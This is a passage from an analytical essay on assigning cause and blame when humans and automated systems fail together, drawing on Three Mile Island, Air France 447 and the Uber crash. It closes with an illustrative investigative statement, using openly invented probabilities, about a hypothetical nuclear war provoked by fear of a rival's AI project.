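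One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

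The operators had made serious mistakes. But managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out instruments that would have shown the operators what was happening. If the company had only dismissed the operators, their replacements would have faced the same misleading panel. The presidential commission also emphasised human failures, but it recommended better control-room design, which was more likely than dismissals to prevent another accident.

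Testing people and machines separately can miss such problems, as Elish argues about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation that the crash was caused mainly by how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not failed in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame. Similarly, a nuclear warning system and its officers could each pass all their tests without anyone having tested whether the officers understood the system's display at three in the morning.

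*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that putting a "human in the loop" often shifts blame to that person. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, the nurse assigned to check its advice takes the blame for missing the error. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that the danger is greatest when the human check is only a rubber stamp. Promises of human control over nuclear weapons could therefore make blame less accurate if the person in control had no way to check the machine.

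In the Information case, the two officers fit Elish's description better than the leader. They had little time and did not design the display, while the leader had the authority to demand an independent source of warning. Filler warns that leaders may shift blame to operators by claiming that they themselves lacked knowledge or control. After the Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She may have deserved her conviction, but it did not address the decision by Uber's engineers to switch off the emergency brake.

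Looking for fault can also uncover causes. An investigator who asks why a supplier skipped a test may find that its contract rewarded early delivery, and that other suppliers have the same contract. Holding separate inquiries into cause and fault, as aviation does, is a better way to avoid scapegoats than giving up the search for fault. Under international rules, the sole objective of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and courts can consider blame and liability in their own proceedings. Investigators of a war could likewise publish their findings about causes separately from their findings about fault.

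### A model statement for the Fear case

The following statement shows how investigators might report on the Fear case. The probabilities are invented, and the findings on fault assume no evidence beyond what the case describes.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Immediate decision | The leader ordered a nuclear strike on the rival's main computing centres after three weeks of discussion. The leader had legal authority, accurate intelligence and advisers who disagreed. The rival retaliated. |
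| AI's route to the decision | Fear. The rival was building AI that would have let it disable the leader's nuclear forces within a year. No AI system advised the leader, supplied false information or shortened the time available. |
| Change in probability | The project raised the chance of nuclear war between the two states that year from about 1% to about 6%, an increase of five percentage points. This particular war would almost certainly not have happened without the project, which was its target. |
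| Assumptions | The same leader would have been in office without the project. The rival had no other way to threaten the leader's forces that year. The estimate of 1% allows for any war that the project might have prevented. |
| Parties at fault | The leader, for starting a nuclear war over a danger that was up to a year away. No fault established on the part of the rival government, because there is no evidence that it was reckless or refused a workable inspection scheme. No fault established on the part of the project's engineers. |

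The five-point increase assumes that the rival would not have gained the same ability that year without the AI project. If there was a 30% chance that it would have done so by other means, such as better sonar and satellites, and that this would have frightened the leader just as much, the chance of war without the project would have been 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. The project would then have added 3.5 percentage points.

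New evidence may change a finding about either responsibility or probability without changing the other in the same way. If documents showed that the rival had rejected an inspection scheme that would have reassured the leader, the rival's government would be at fault too, but the estimate of how much the project raised the chance of war could stay the same. If the leader's private papers showed a firm plan to attack before the project began, investigators would have to lower their estimate of AI's part in the war, while the leader would be at least as much to blame.
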